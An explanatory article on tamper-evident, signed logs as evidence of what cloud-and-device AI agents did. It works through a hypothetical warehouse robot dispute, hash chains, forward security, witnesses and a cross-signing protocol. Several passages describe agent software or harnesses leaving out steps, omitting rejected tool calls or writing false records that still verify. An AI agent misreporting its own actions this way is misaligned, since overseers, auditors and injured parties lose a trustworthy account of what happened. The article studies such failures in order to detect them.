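# Hash-chained, hardware-signed logs as evidence of what AI agents did in the cloud and on devices

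## What the records are for, and the parts they are built from

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can call other software, send messages or move equipment. Many agents now work in two places, with a model in a data centre (the cloud side) making the plan and software on a robot, vehicle or home hub (the device side) carrying it out. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026), for example, describes a small home-automation set-up that connects models running at cloud providers to three local machines, which switch real lights and read motion sensors.

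Both sides normally keep a log, a list of records with one for each event: a command, a call to another program, a motor action. After an accident, the logs may be the only account of what the agent did, and the verifier (the auditor, accident investigator or court expert who has to check them) was not there. A hash-chained, hardware-signed log adds two things to an ordinary log. Each record carries a short fingerprint of the record before it, so that the verifier can detect later edits. A chip that never releases its key signs the log, so that the verifier can tell which machine it came from.

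### The dispute over door 9

In a hypothetical case, a logistics company runs a planning agent in the cloud, and the agent sends warehouse robot R17 a command to open door 7. The network then fails. During the failure, R17 opens door 9, and the door injures a worker. The company, as the agent's operator, produces a cloud log that contains only one command, to open door 7. The robot's maker produces a log from R17 in which the robot receives a command to open door 9 and obeys it. The worker's lawyer sees only what the company and the maker choose to hand over.

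Neither log settles the matter. Each is a file on machines its keeper controls, and anyone who can edit it can change a 7 to a 9 without leaving a trace. The clocks also disagree. If the cloud log puts the command at 14:02:07 and R17's log puts the opening at 14:02:01, then either the robot moved before anyone told it to or one clock is wrong, and R17 couldn't correct its clock while the network was down. The most serious problem is that nothing links the opening of door 9 to a particular command. Until someone can show which log is right, it remains possible that the message arrived garbled, that an older order for door 9 was still waiting in a queue, or that the robot's own software made a choice when the connection dropped.

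Real agent logs can be less complete than these two. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can see that an action took place but cannot reconstruct it. The warehouse equivalent would be a record reading "door command executed", with no door number. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that the records can be hard to find, because they are often scattered across separate streams with no common structure.

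A Florida court case resembled the R17 dispute. In April 2019 a car with its driver-assistance system switched on killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* recounts that the car uploaded a detailed snapshot of the collision to the maker's servers within moments, received confirmation, and then marked its own copy for deletion. The maker later said that it did not have the data. The injured side's lawyers obtained the car's computer, which the police still had in storage, and a specialist found the snapshot on a copy of its contents, along with proof that the servers had received it. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that the maker had withheld the data on purpose, but she made it pay for the recovery. The jury returned a $243 million verdict against the company. The Independent's *Judge orders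 Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* reports that the judge has since refused to overturn it and that an appeal is expected. The company had controlled both the cloud copy and the software that deleted the car's copy, and the other side got its evidence because the police had kept the car's computer.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls what the parties to such a dispute lack "agent nonrepudiation". The first step is to decide which actions count, such as every door command. For each of those actions, the log must hold an entry that binds together who performed it, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the order of events. The binding must prevent anyone, including the agent and its operator, from later denying or altering any of these without the check failing and identifying the altered entry.

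### Hashes, keys and chips

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a value of fixed length, the hash. The US standards institute NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which applies to the federal government, requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a hash chosen in advance, or two inputs with the same hash. "R17 open door 7" and "R17 open door 9" differ by one character, yet their hashes under the common SHA-256 function look unrelated. A lawyer who wrote down the hash of R17's log on the evening of the accident could use it a year later to check whether the file had changed. A hash stored next to the data gives much less protection. NIST's general guideline on cryptography points out that an adversary can alter the data and compute a new hash, and it advises against relying on a hash alone unless that risk is very low.

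In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before. Suppose R17 writes "command received", then "connection lost", then "door 9 opened". Editing the first record breaks the link in the second, and repairing the second breaks the link in the third. The newest hash, called the head, therefore depends on every earlier record. This exposes a forgery only if a party the forger doesn't control already holds the old head. That party is called a witness, and it usually keeps a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's length and head at one moment. Without a witness, a forger who also has the signing key can rebuild the whole chain, and every link will verify.

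A Merkle tree does a similar job for large batches. It hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. Proving that the door record is one of eight under a given root takes three further hashes, and proving the same for one record among a million takes about twenty. The operator could prove to a court that the record belongs to the batch without handing over the rest of that night's records. *Mandato* (2026), a design that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, computes such roots over batches of records and has an outside service timestamp them.

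None of this shows who wrote a record. To show that, the writer needs a secret, and the kind of secret determines who can be convinced. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key, and checking it takes the same key. If only the cloud side and R17 share a key, and "open door 7" arrives with a valid tag, the software on R17 can conclude that the cloud side sent it, because R17 did not make the tag itself. This keeps a stranger from opening doors, but it is nearly useless in the dispute. If the maker shows the court "open door 9" with a valid tag, the operator can reply that the robot made the tag, and the tag cannot show which account is true. The court's expert would also need the key to check the tag, and anyone with the key can forge one. NIST states the general rule that when several parties know the key, each can verify that the data is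 unchanged, but not which of the others produced it.

Many companies run their agents on shared API keys (the passwords one program presents to another), so a log entry identifies the key but not which agent used it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 45.6% of organisations use shared keys for their agents, while only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity of its own.

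A digital signature removes the symmetry. The signer holds a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which can only check them. If the cloud side signs "R17, open door 7, command 4411", then the maker, the lawyer and the court's expert can all verify the command, but none of them could have produced it. If R17's log contains a signed command for door 9, the operator must explain either the command or how it lost control of its key. If the maker cannot produce such a command, its claim that the robot obeyed an order is unsupported. The same reasoning applies to the maker if R17 signs its own record of the opening. NIST adds in a footnote that whether a signer can disown a signature is ultimately a legal decision, to which the cryptography only contributes.

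A public key is a long number, so somebody has to vouch that it belongs to R17. A trusted body called the certification authority does this by signing a certificate, a statement that binds the key to its owner. Without that assurance, NIST observes, anyone with a key pair could sign a message and claim it came from the President.

The last part is signing hardware, a chip or a walled-off area of a processor that holds the private key and makes signatures on request without releasing the key. A thief who copies R17's disk gets the log but cannot sign as R17. Some of these chips also provide attestation, a signed statement of which software the machine started. The chip protects the key but cannot check what happened at the door, so a program that has taken over the robot can send it a false statement and get back a valid signature.

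### Who might falsify the record

In the warehouse, at least five parties could have a motive or an occasion to falsify the record, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | What it could do to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Whatever the break-in reached: the network link, a cloud account, the robot's software | Send a false command, then erase the traces |
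| The agent software itself | What gets written down in the first place | Leave out a step, or record one that never happened |
| Operator | The cloud log, the cloud side's signing key, often the storage for both logs | Remove the command for door 9 and sign a clean log; show the insurer one version and the court another (equivocation) |
| Owner of the device | The robot's body, power, network and disk | Pull the plug, reset the clock, cut off the newest records (truncation) |
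| Maker | The robot's built-in software, its updates, often the keys installed at the factory | Change what R17 logs; sign as R17 with a retained copy of its key |

The agent software belongs on this list even if nobody designed it to mislead. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the harness, the code that runs tools on the model's behalf and also writes the log. One widely used harness accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and saves a record that is accurate line by line but omits both the reply and the rejection. The researchers also had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A second vendor's model judged the same code and also found none.

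If the maker generates R17's key pair in the factory, it has seen the private key, and NIST notes that anyone who generates keys for someone else must be trusted not to pose as the keys' owner. One company can also hold more than one role, as in the Florida case, where the same company made the car and ran the servers.

In most designs, something other than the agent writes the log. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate component signs a record of every action that needs a credential, using a key that the agent never holds. Each service the agent contacts receives the current head of the chain and so becomes a witness. An administrator of the host machine can still switch the component off, but the missing heartbeat signal leaves a provable gap. Such a log is tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists deletion after an incident,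 manipulated records and a mismatch between the approved and the executed action among the threats, and says that its evidence layer prevents none of them.

### Changed, incomplete or false

Whatever the design, a verifier with R17's log has to find out whether anyone has changed it, whether it is complete, and whether it is true. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though people who sell or praise "tamper-proof logs" tend to conflate them.

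Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. Hash chains and signatures are designed to provide integrity, and the evidence is most exact for this property. It consists of mathematical proofs, protocol designs, laboratory attacks on the chips that hold the keys, and measurements of the overhead of signing.

Completeness means that every event that should be in the log is there. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a limit on it by comparing two possible worlds. In the warehouse, the cloud side might send only the command for door 7 on one night, and on another also send a command for door 9 without logging it. The cloud log would be identical on both nights, with the same signatures and the same head, so no method that reads only this log can distinguish them, however strong its cryptography. *Mandato* promises auditors completeness as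 well as integrity, but by this argument it can deliver completeness only for actions visible to its own command checkpoint.

It helps to have a second writer, a party outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Zhao gives a constructed teaching example about office email. The agent logs what it sent, an authorisation server logs what a person approved, and the mail gateway logs what went out. For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the hash of the attachment, so the finding is solid. Later, the agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the gateway's log lists four. The auditor still cannot say that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. For R17, the second writer might be the building's door controller. Evidence on completeness comes from proofs like Zhao's, experiments that compare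 an agent's log with an independent one, and counts of the records that real systems lose.

Truth means that the entries match what happened. Suppose the map in R17's memory has doors 7 and 9 swapped. The robot opens door 9, writes "door 7 opened", and signs it. The record is unaltered and complete, but it is wrong. According to NIST, MACs do not detect errors made before the MAC was computed, and the same is true of signatures and chains. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness write false records as it ran, and its hash chain still verified. There is less evidence on truth than on the other two properties, and it comes mainly from controlled experiments and from disputes in which someone happened to find another source.

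A court may also need facts that a true and complete list of actions does not contain. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers whether a human was able to intervene. That depends on whether somebody had both the authority and the time to stop the action. A log does not show either if it records only what the machine did, when, and whether it had permission. For the injured worker, whether anyone in the control room could have stopped door 9 may matter as much as who ordered it open.

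## Proofs about a single log: what a signed hash chain detects

One line of notation defines a hash chain, and most of what the chain detects or misses follows from that line. Let mᵢ be the i-th record in robot R17's log, and H a hash function such as SHA-256. The chain value for the record is

hᵢ = H(i, hᵢ₋₁, H(mᵢ))

where h₀ is a fixed starting value that everyone knows. R17's key then signs (L, i, hᵢ), in which L identifies the log.

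The term hᵢ₋₁ ties the record to everything before it. The record enters only as a hash, so the company can keep the text elsewhere, encrypt it or delete it, and the chain will still verify. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses this separation in a logging system for AI agents. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets the decryption keys for only those three. A hash hides little when the text is easy to guess, though. Anyone can hash "door 1 opened", "door 2 opened" and so on until one matches, so short records need random padding.

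The number i fixes the record's position, so the verifier can require records numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without gaps. A signed i also shows how long the log was when the key signed it. L, the log's identity, prevents swaps between logs. R17 may start a new log every night under the same key, and without L the maker could present Monday's uneventful log as Tuesday's. In *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that writes the internet's technical standards), Mih (2026) forms this identity from the producer's name and a name for the log.

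Hash functions work on bytes, so the software also needs a fixed rule for turning a record into bytes. Without one, two programs may save the same record with its fields in a different order, and the hashes will differ even though nobody has changed the record. A worse fault is that two different records can share a hash without anyone breaking the hash function. For example, if the software simply joins the field values, "door 1, robot 17" and "door 11, robot 7" both become "117". Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with a fixed field order and a single form for each number. For records in the common text format JSON, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points to a published scheme that does the same job.

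### Why tampering behind a signed head fails

Suppose R17's log from the night of the accident holds five records:

1. command received
2. connection lost
3. door 9 opened
4. contact sensor triggered
5. emergency stop

The worker's lawyer has the signed head (L, 5, h₅) and then receives an altered list of records. How could that list pass the check?

The lawyer's expert recomputes the chain from h₀ and gets h′₅, and the signature must be valid for (L, 5, h′₅). If R17's key never signed that combination, somebody has forged a signature. If the key did sign it, and signs only one head for each number, then h′₅ equals h₅. H produced h₅ from (5, h₄, H(m₅)) and h′₅ from (5, h′₄, H(m′₅)). If these inputs differ, somebody has found a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. If they are the same, then h′₄ equals h₄ and the two versions of record 5 have the same hash, so the versions are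 either identical or a collision themselves. The same argument applies to h₄, then h₃, down to h₀. Since the lists differ somewhere, one of these steps must reveal a collision.

This covers edits, including reordering, which edits several positions at once. Inserting or deleting a record leaves six or four records, so the last record's number cannot match the signed 5. Anyone who can alter the signed log without detection can therefore also forge signatures or find collisions. For SHA-256, the best general way to find a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations, far more than all the world's computers could perform.

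### What the chain alone misses

The proof starts from a head that the verifier already trusts. Take that head away and three kinds of falsification pass every check.

Truncation is the easiest of these attacks. If R17 signs each record as it writes it, the disk holds a valid signature on (L, 2, h₂). Anyone who has the disk can then delete records 3, 4 and 5 without a key and hand over a log that ends with "connection lost", which looks like the log of a robot that lost power.

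Anyone who can use the signing key, such as an intruder on R17 or a maker who kept a copy, can change record 3 to "door 7 opened", then rebuild and re-sign the chain from that record on.

Equivocation, in which the same person keeps both versions to show to different audiences, carries a risk for the forger that the other two do not. If the audiences compare their copies, they will find two validly signed versions of record 5 of the same log, with different hashes. An honest signer never produces such a pair, so the pair proves misconduct to anyone with the public key.

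### Keys that change after every record

One response is to limit what someone can do with a stolen key. In a forward-secure log, the device changes its key as the log grows, deriving each new key from the previous one with a one-way function and then erasing the previous one. An intruder who breaks into R17 after record 5 finds key 6 and cannot work backwards to keys 1 to 5.

Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed an idea from their 1997 technical report. Their design divides time into periods, numbers the records within each, and ends every period with a record that gives the count. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, changed the key after every record and combined this with a hash chain. Their logging machine shares its first key with a trusted server before logging starts. It then computes a MAC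 over each new chain value with the current key, hashes that key to get the next, and overwrites the old one. The server can recompute all the keys from the first, so it can check any MAC. At the end, the machine writes a closing record and erases its last key. After that, even an attacker who fully controls the machine cannot alter the file undetected.

Schneier and Kelsey were plain about the limits of their method. Nothing protects records that the machine writes after the break-in, because the intruder can then make it write anything. Cryptography can reveal deletion but can't prevent it; prevention takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. (They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.) If the machine has a fast, reliable and permanent link to the server, it may as well send every record there at once. The method was made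 for machines without such a link, such as R17 during a network failure.

To verify record j, the server must derive every key up to j, which *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) raises as a practical limit. A modern laptop can compute the million hashes needed for a million records in about a second, so the other difficulty the paper raises, managing changing keys on small devices, is probably more serious. The tags are also MACs, so an outside expert must either ask the server to verify them or be given a key that also allows forging them. In *Logcrypt*, Holt and Seamons (2005) used public keys to separate writing the log from verifying it.

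Ma and Tsudik pointed out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) that none of these designs prevents truncation, in which an intruder deletes the end of the log. On R17, the intruder deletes records 3 to 5 and leaves record 2 with its valid tag. The intruder cannot add anything after record 2, or close the log properly, because key 3 no longer exists. But a sudden power cut also leaves a log without a closing record, and the server doesn't know how many records to expect. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), which presents a fast logging system called Nitro, identifies the same threat in every system that stores unencrypted tags next to readable records.

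Ma and Tsudik also found a subtler problem in the Schneier-Kelsey design, which lets a visiting auditor check the chain on the spot and send only the last chain value and its tag to the server. Suppose R17 last uploaded after record 1, and the intruder gets in after record 3 and has key 4. The intruder rewrites records 2 and 3, recomputes the chain, and makes correct tags from record 4 onwards. The old tags on records 2 and 3 are now wrong, but the auditor doesn't check them. The server detects the fraud only when it receives the whole log and checks every tag.

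Their remedy is to keep a single tag for the entire log. After each record, the device computes a MAC on that record, hashes it together with the running tag to get a new running tag, and erases both the MAC and the old tag. After record 5, only the tag for all five exists. To pass off the first two records as the whole log, the intruder would need the tag as it stood after record 2, which nobody can reconstruct without the erased keys. An old backup of the disk might still contain that tag, which is one reason designers use hardware counters that only go up.

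When one tag covers the whole log, a verifier who wants to check one record must check all of them. Ma and Tsudik considered keeping the individual signatures as well, but anyone can combine signatures, so anyone could then build a valid tag for a shortened log. Preventing that requires a further extension. Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues (2017) observe in *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures* that few schemes resist truncation, and that those that do tend to need a lot of memory or to fail when a single record is damaged. They propose a scheme intended to avoid both problems.

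Ma and Tsudik replaced the MACs with signatures that combine in the same way, so that outsiders could check the log, and tried three versions on a 1.73 GHz laptop. The fastest took 5.6 milliseconds to sign a record and 21 seconds to verify 10,000 of them. The slowest took 30 milliseconds to sign a record and five and a half minutes to verify 10,000.

### Short proofs about long logs

Forward security assumes that a device is honest until somebody breaks into it. In the warehouse dispute, the operator and the maker may be dishonest from the start, and an evolving key doesn't stop anyone who recorded the first one. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead treats whoever keeps the log as completely untrusted. In its design, the log-keeper publishes a signed commitment after each new record, and auditors demand two kinds of proof. An inclusion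 proof shows that a particular record is in the log that a given commitment covers. A consistency proof shows that a later log contains the earlier one unchanged, with new records only at the end.

A hash chain can provide both, but only if the prover supplies the hash of every record in between. For a long log, a Merkle tree requires far fewer hashes. For R17's five records, the tree pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, joins the two pairs, and adds record 5 at the top. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the prover supplies the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the hash of record 5. The verifier hashes record 3, combines the result with these hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the signed root.

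For a consistency proof, suppose the building's door controller, which R17 reaches by short-range radio, stored the root after record 3 and later receives the root for all five records. R17 sends it the hashes of records 3, 4 and 5 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The controller rebuilds the old root from the combined hash and record 3's hash, and the new root from all four hashes. If somebody changed record 3 to "door 7 opened" in the meantime, no set of four hashes will produce both roots unless there is a hash collision.

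With five records, the tree saves nothing over sending all the hashes, but with a million it saves a great deal. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses essentially the same tree, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the exact rules. For a million records, an inclusion proof takes twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. In the chain defined above, proving that a randomly chosen record lies behind the head would take half a million hashes on average, about 16 megabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report 3 kilobytes with a tree and 800 megabytes with a chain.

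Whether this matters depends on the size of the log. R17 might write 10,000 records in a night, and their hashes total 320 kilobytes, which any auditor can download. A cloud service that keeps one log for a thousand robots has many more hashes, so it needs the tree.

The tree has another use in a lawsuit. Crosby and Wallach let the writer flag certain records, and each node of the tree carries the flag if anything beneath it does. The hashes cover the flags. R17 could flag every record that concerns a door. The operator would then hand over the flagged records and only hashes for everything else, and the lawyer could check that no hidden branch contains a flag. This would prove that the operator has withheld no flagged record, provided that the software set the flags correctly when it wrote the records.

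These proofs work only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach write that if the log-keeper knows nobody will ever audit a certain commitment, it can tamper with the records behind that commitment, and the log is by definition not tamper-evident. A log-keeper can also equivocate by building two separate trees and giving each audience valid proofs from a different tree. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log that does this evades their auditing, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

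### Witnesses

To prevent equivocation, the operator has to give somebody else a commitment to one version of the log. Mih's draft describes how to do this for a private log. The producer keeps the records and sends out only a small signed checkpoint containing the log's size and root, the previous checkpoint's size and root, and the time. The producer may also have to promise a maximum interval between checkpoints, so that a missing one is a warning.

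A witness must compare the checkpoint's "previous" size and root with the last checkpoint it accepted for that log, and check the consistency proof between them. If they don't match, it must refuse to countersign and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering, never as a glitch to retry. Mih distinguishes a witness from a service that only timestamps whatever it receives. Such a service shows that a checkpoint existed at a certain time, but a forger could have it timestamp two conflicting histories. Mih also doesn't count a witness run by the producer, and calls it a replica.

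Witnesses address all three gaps, but only for the records their checkpoints cover. Once an independent witness holds a checkpoint for five records, nobody can pass off a two-record log as complete or rewrite record 3, even with the stolen key. Equivocation requires hiding the other version from every witness that a verifier might ask, which gets harder with each witness added. The witnesses learn very little, since checkpoints reveal only the log's size and how quickly it grows.

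Records written after the last witnessed checkpoint have no such protection, and for R17 these are the ones that matter, because the door opened while the robot was offline. Its connection failed before record 2, and it could not send a checkpoint to a distant witness until the connection returned. While offline, the robot depends on its evolving keys, its signing hardware and any witness within reach. In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines that do not trust each other could act as witnesses by regularly entering one another's current chain values in their own logs. If R17 had swapped values with two other robots in the aisle, a forger who changed R17's log would have to alter the other two logs as well.

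### Where to deposit a checkpoint

Designers usually choose among four places. The simplest outside one is a timestamp authority, a service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs the two together. A dishonest authority could sign a false date. In 1990, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed including in every timestamp the hash of the one before, and regularly publishing the newest link somewhere many people see, such as a newspaper. The authority then cannot insert a backdated timestamp into the sequence undetected, and the proof depends on the published value instead of a secret key. The company Surety opened the first commercial service of this kind in January 1995.

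The second place is a transparency log, a public tree like those used for website certificates, with witnesses who countersign its checkpoints. The third is a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under common rules. The fourth is the operator's own write-once storage, where software can add data but not overwrite it.

| Place | Whom one must trust | Delay | Cost | If it disappears |
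|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority and its key; with linked timestamps, mainly the published links | One request and reply | Low | Old timestamps still verify if the parties kept copies, along with the authority's certificate |
| Transparency log with witnesses | At least one honest witness among those consulted | Checkpoint interval plus the witnesses' reply | Low | Copies held by witnesses and clients still verify |
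| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running and its history stays fixed | Batch interval plus confirmation | About $0.002 to $7 per checkpoint, depending on the network | Deposits outlive the operator; if the chain halts, new records wait unprotected |
| Operator's write-once storage | The operator | Almost none | The storage itself | The evidence goes with it |

The dollar figures come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose comparison also rates the timestamp authority and the transparency log as cheap, without measuring either. On the last row, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own domain still requires trusting the operator. A company could write different histories to two write-once disks and discard one of the disks.

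### What Agent Flight Recorder measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and tested a prototype of the blockchain option in about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts each of an agent's tool calls and records what the model proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed, along with the sources consulted, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task. It chains the entries and gathers every 100 of them into a Merkle tree. It then adds the root Mₜ of batch t to a second chain, Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁), and a short program on the blockchain stores Rₜ with a pointer to its predecessor. If an entire batch is missing, the next batch's pointer has no matching record.

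The researchers tested what each layer detects by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone detected all reorderings and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event, which has no successor to expose a change. It also missed every fork, a second version of the log that branches off from a shared beginning. Adding the trees detected these two changes to the last event as well, and comparison with the roots on the blockchain exposed every fork. There were no false alarms.

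These results agree with the theory, but they depend on how the test was set up. The chain's head was unsigned. A signed head would have caught the edit to the last event, though not its removal. The 10,000 events divide exactly into batches of 100, so the last event was in a completed batch. A robot that stops partway through a batch leaves up to 99 events outside any tree. The researchers note that detecting the removal of the log's last events after a break-in requires a copy stored on another machine.

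The overhead is small. The paper reports an added delay of about 48 microseconds per event, but by its own measurements that is the total logging time. Plain logging took 20 microseconds, so the protection added about 27. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Preparing the blockchain transaction at the end of each batch took up to about 30 milliseconds.

To estimate blockchain fees, the researchers sent 100 transactions to a test network and projected prices from the computation used. With batches of 100, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk. Larger batches cost less but leave more events unprotected. At one event per second, the unprotected window is 100 seconds for a batch of 100 and about 17 minutes for a batch of 1,000. A robot that continuously logs one event per second would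 cost about $2 a day on the cheaper network, and a thousand such robots would cost about $2,000. A company running them could cut the total to about $2 a day by combining the robots' roots in one tree and anchoring only the top.

Bindschaedler and colleagues make the best case against using a blockchain themselves. They accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where two parties have agreed on an auditor. They defend the blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on anyone to trust, but they did not test it against the simpler options. Even these parties need some prior agreement, because the verifier must know which blockchain program and which sender belong to R17. Somebody must also have kept the records, since a lost file cannot be recovered from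 a root on the chain. An operator can also delay its deposits without being noticed unless someone is watching.

In the warehouse case, the operator and the maker signed a contract before R17 arrived, and they could have used it to name either a timestamp authority or a pair of witnesses. The injured worker was not a party to that contract but needs only a depositary that neither company controls, and it does not have to be a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense when agents from companies with no prior relationship hand tasks to one another.

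### What the proofs assume

All these proofs assume that the hash function and signature scheme are sound, that the verifier has the right public key, and that the secret key has not leaked. Forward security also requires that the device can erase old keys. Schneier and Kelsey state this assumption, but it is less safe than it sounds because flash storage often writes new data to a new location and leaves the old data in place for a while.

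The proofs can be wrong. Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, broke three logging schemes that had been published with security proofs, and located the errors in the proofs. Two of the three were the faster signature versions that Ma and Tsudik had timed on their laptop, so only their slowest timing is for a scheme that his attacks did not break. Even a correct proof may not apply to the program that uses the scheme. Dörre and Ottenhues examined the forward-secure sealing in journald, the logging system that almost all modern Linux distributions install by default. They found and implemented several attacks, which they trace to a gap between the mathematical model of the building blocks and the way the larger program uses them. Anyone who relies on a sealed log from a Linux-based robot therefore needs to know which version of the software sealed it.

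Even a correct proof about correct software covers only what went into the log. Mih's draft says that witnessed checkpoints establish "completeness", but it applies the word only to the committed sequence. It adds that the checkpoints cannot show that the producer entered every record it created or that it kept no second log. The checkpoints also don't show whether an entry is true.

A signed hash chain is weaker evidence of when a record was written than its timestamps suggest. A checkpoint that a witness received at 15:00 proves that the records it covers existed by 15:00, but R17 could have written "14:02:01, door 9 opened" at 14:55. To prove that a record was written after a certain moment, the record has to include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as a witness's latest countersignature. R17 received no countersignature or similar value while the connection was down.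 Its chain fixes the order in which it wrote records 2 to 5, but only the robot's own clock shows whether they came before or after events in the cloud.

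## Protocols that join the cloud's log to the device's log

Even if the company and the robot's maker each kept a perfect hash chain, signed with a key that nobody has stolen, the two logs would not settle the dispute over door 9. The company's chain records sending "open door 7", the maker's records receiving "open door 9", and both verify from end to end. Each signature binds only its signer. No hash in one chain depends on a hash in the other, so either side could have written its whole log the morning after the accident.

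To fix this, each side records the other's signed head in its own log. After that, neither side can rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the signed head that the other side holds.

### One command, there and back

In the simple case, R17 stays connected and opens the right door. The head of the cloud's log is c₀, and the head of R17's log is d₀. Each side has the other's head from their last exchange and the other's public key from when the robot was enrolled.

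1. The cloud side writes the command into its own log as record C1 and computes the new head c₁. It signs c₁ together with the log's identity and the number 1, then sends R17 the record, the previous head c₀ and the signature.
2. R17 recomputes c₁ from c₀ and the record, and checks the signature. If the check fails, R17 discards the message. Otherwise it writes record D1, "command 4411 received", which contains c₁ and the cloud's signature.
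3. R17 opens the door and writes the outcome as record D2.
4. R17 signs its new head d₂ and returns it with D1 and D2 as an acknowledgement.
5. The cloud side runs the same checks and writes C2, which contains d₂ and R17's signature.

With the chain formula from the previous section, the heads are:

c₁ = H(1, c₀, H(C1))
d₁ = H(1, d₀, H(D1)), where D1 contains c₁
d₂ = H(2, d₁, H(D2))
c₂ = H(2, c₁, H(C2)), where C2 contains d₂

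Computing d₁ requires c₁, and computing c₂ requires d₂, so R17 must have written D1 and D2 after C1 existed and before C2 did, whatever the clocks show.

In step 1, the cloud side adds the command to its log before signing, so its signature on the new head c₁ commits it to a log that contains the command. If it instead signed the command together with its old head c₀, it could send the command and then leave it out of the log, and the signature would not contradict the omission.

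| Field | Command from the cloud | Acknowledgement from R17 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log identity and sequence number | Cloud log, 1 | R17's log, 2 | Fixes the message's place in the sender's chain and exposes gaps and repeats |
| Command identifier | 4411 | 4411 | Ties the reply to the order |
| Hash of the arguments | Hash of "door 7" with random padding | The same hash, plus a hash of the outcome | Fixes the content without revealing it to everyone who sees the log |
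| Sender's previous head | c₀ | d₁ | Lets the receiver compute the new head |
| Peer head | d₀ | c₁ | Shows how much of the other log the sender had seen |
| Expiry | 14:03:07 | None | Stops a delayed or replayed order |
| Signature | On the cloud log's identity, 1 and c₁ | On R17's log's identity, 2 and d₂ | Binds the sender to all of the above |

The sequence number and the expiry are needed because a signature does not protect against a genuine message that arrives late or twice. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tried nine attacks on the signed update packages of a disconnected Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Checks of signatures and hashes alone let six of the nine through. A verifier that also checked the version, expiry, revocation and compatibility rejected those six. The packages held documents for a language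 model to consult, but an old order to open a door has the same weakness, because its signature stays valid for as long as the key does.

Expiry depends on the receiver's clock, however. If R17's clock is twelve seconds behind, R17 will accept a command up to twelve seconds after it should have expired. That delay is probably tolerable for a door but may not be for a vehicle.

If R17 sends only one acknowledgement, when the job ends, the cloud side also has nothing from R17 during a long job. It is better for R17 to return a signed receipt as soon as it has logged the command, and a second signed message with the outcome.

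### PeerReview and what it guarantees

This exchange resembles the one in *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a protocol for networks whose machines belong to different owners. With every message, the sender includes its previous hash, the record's number and a signature on the new hash, and the receiver replies at once in the same form. Each log entry for a received message must include the sender's signature, so a machine cannot log a message it never received. The signed hash, called an authenticator, took 156 bytes with the algorithms of the time.

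The purpose, as Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, put it, is to resolve "he-said-she-said situations" in which two machines accuse each other. PeerReview does so with two kinds of finding. A machine is *exposed* when somebody holds proof that it broke the rules, and *suspected* when it has failed to answer. The system guarantees that:

- if a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest machine, every honest machine will eventually expose or permanently suspect the offender or an accomplice that passed its messages on;
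- every honest machine will eventually suspect a machine that never acknowledges an honest machine's message, and will go on suspecting it;
- no honest machine is ever exposed, or suspected forever.

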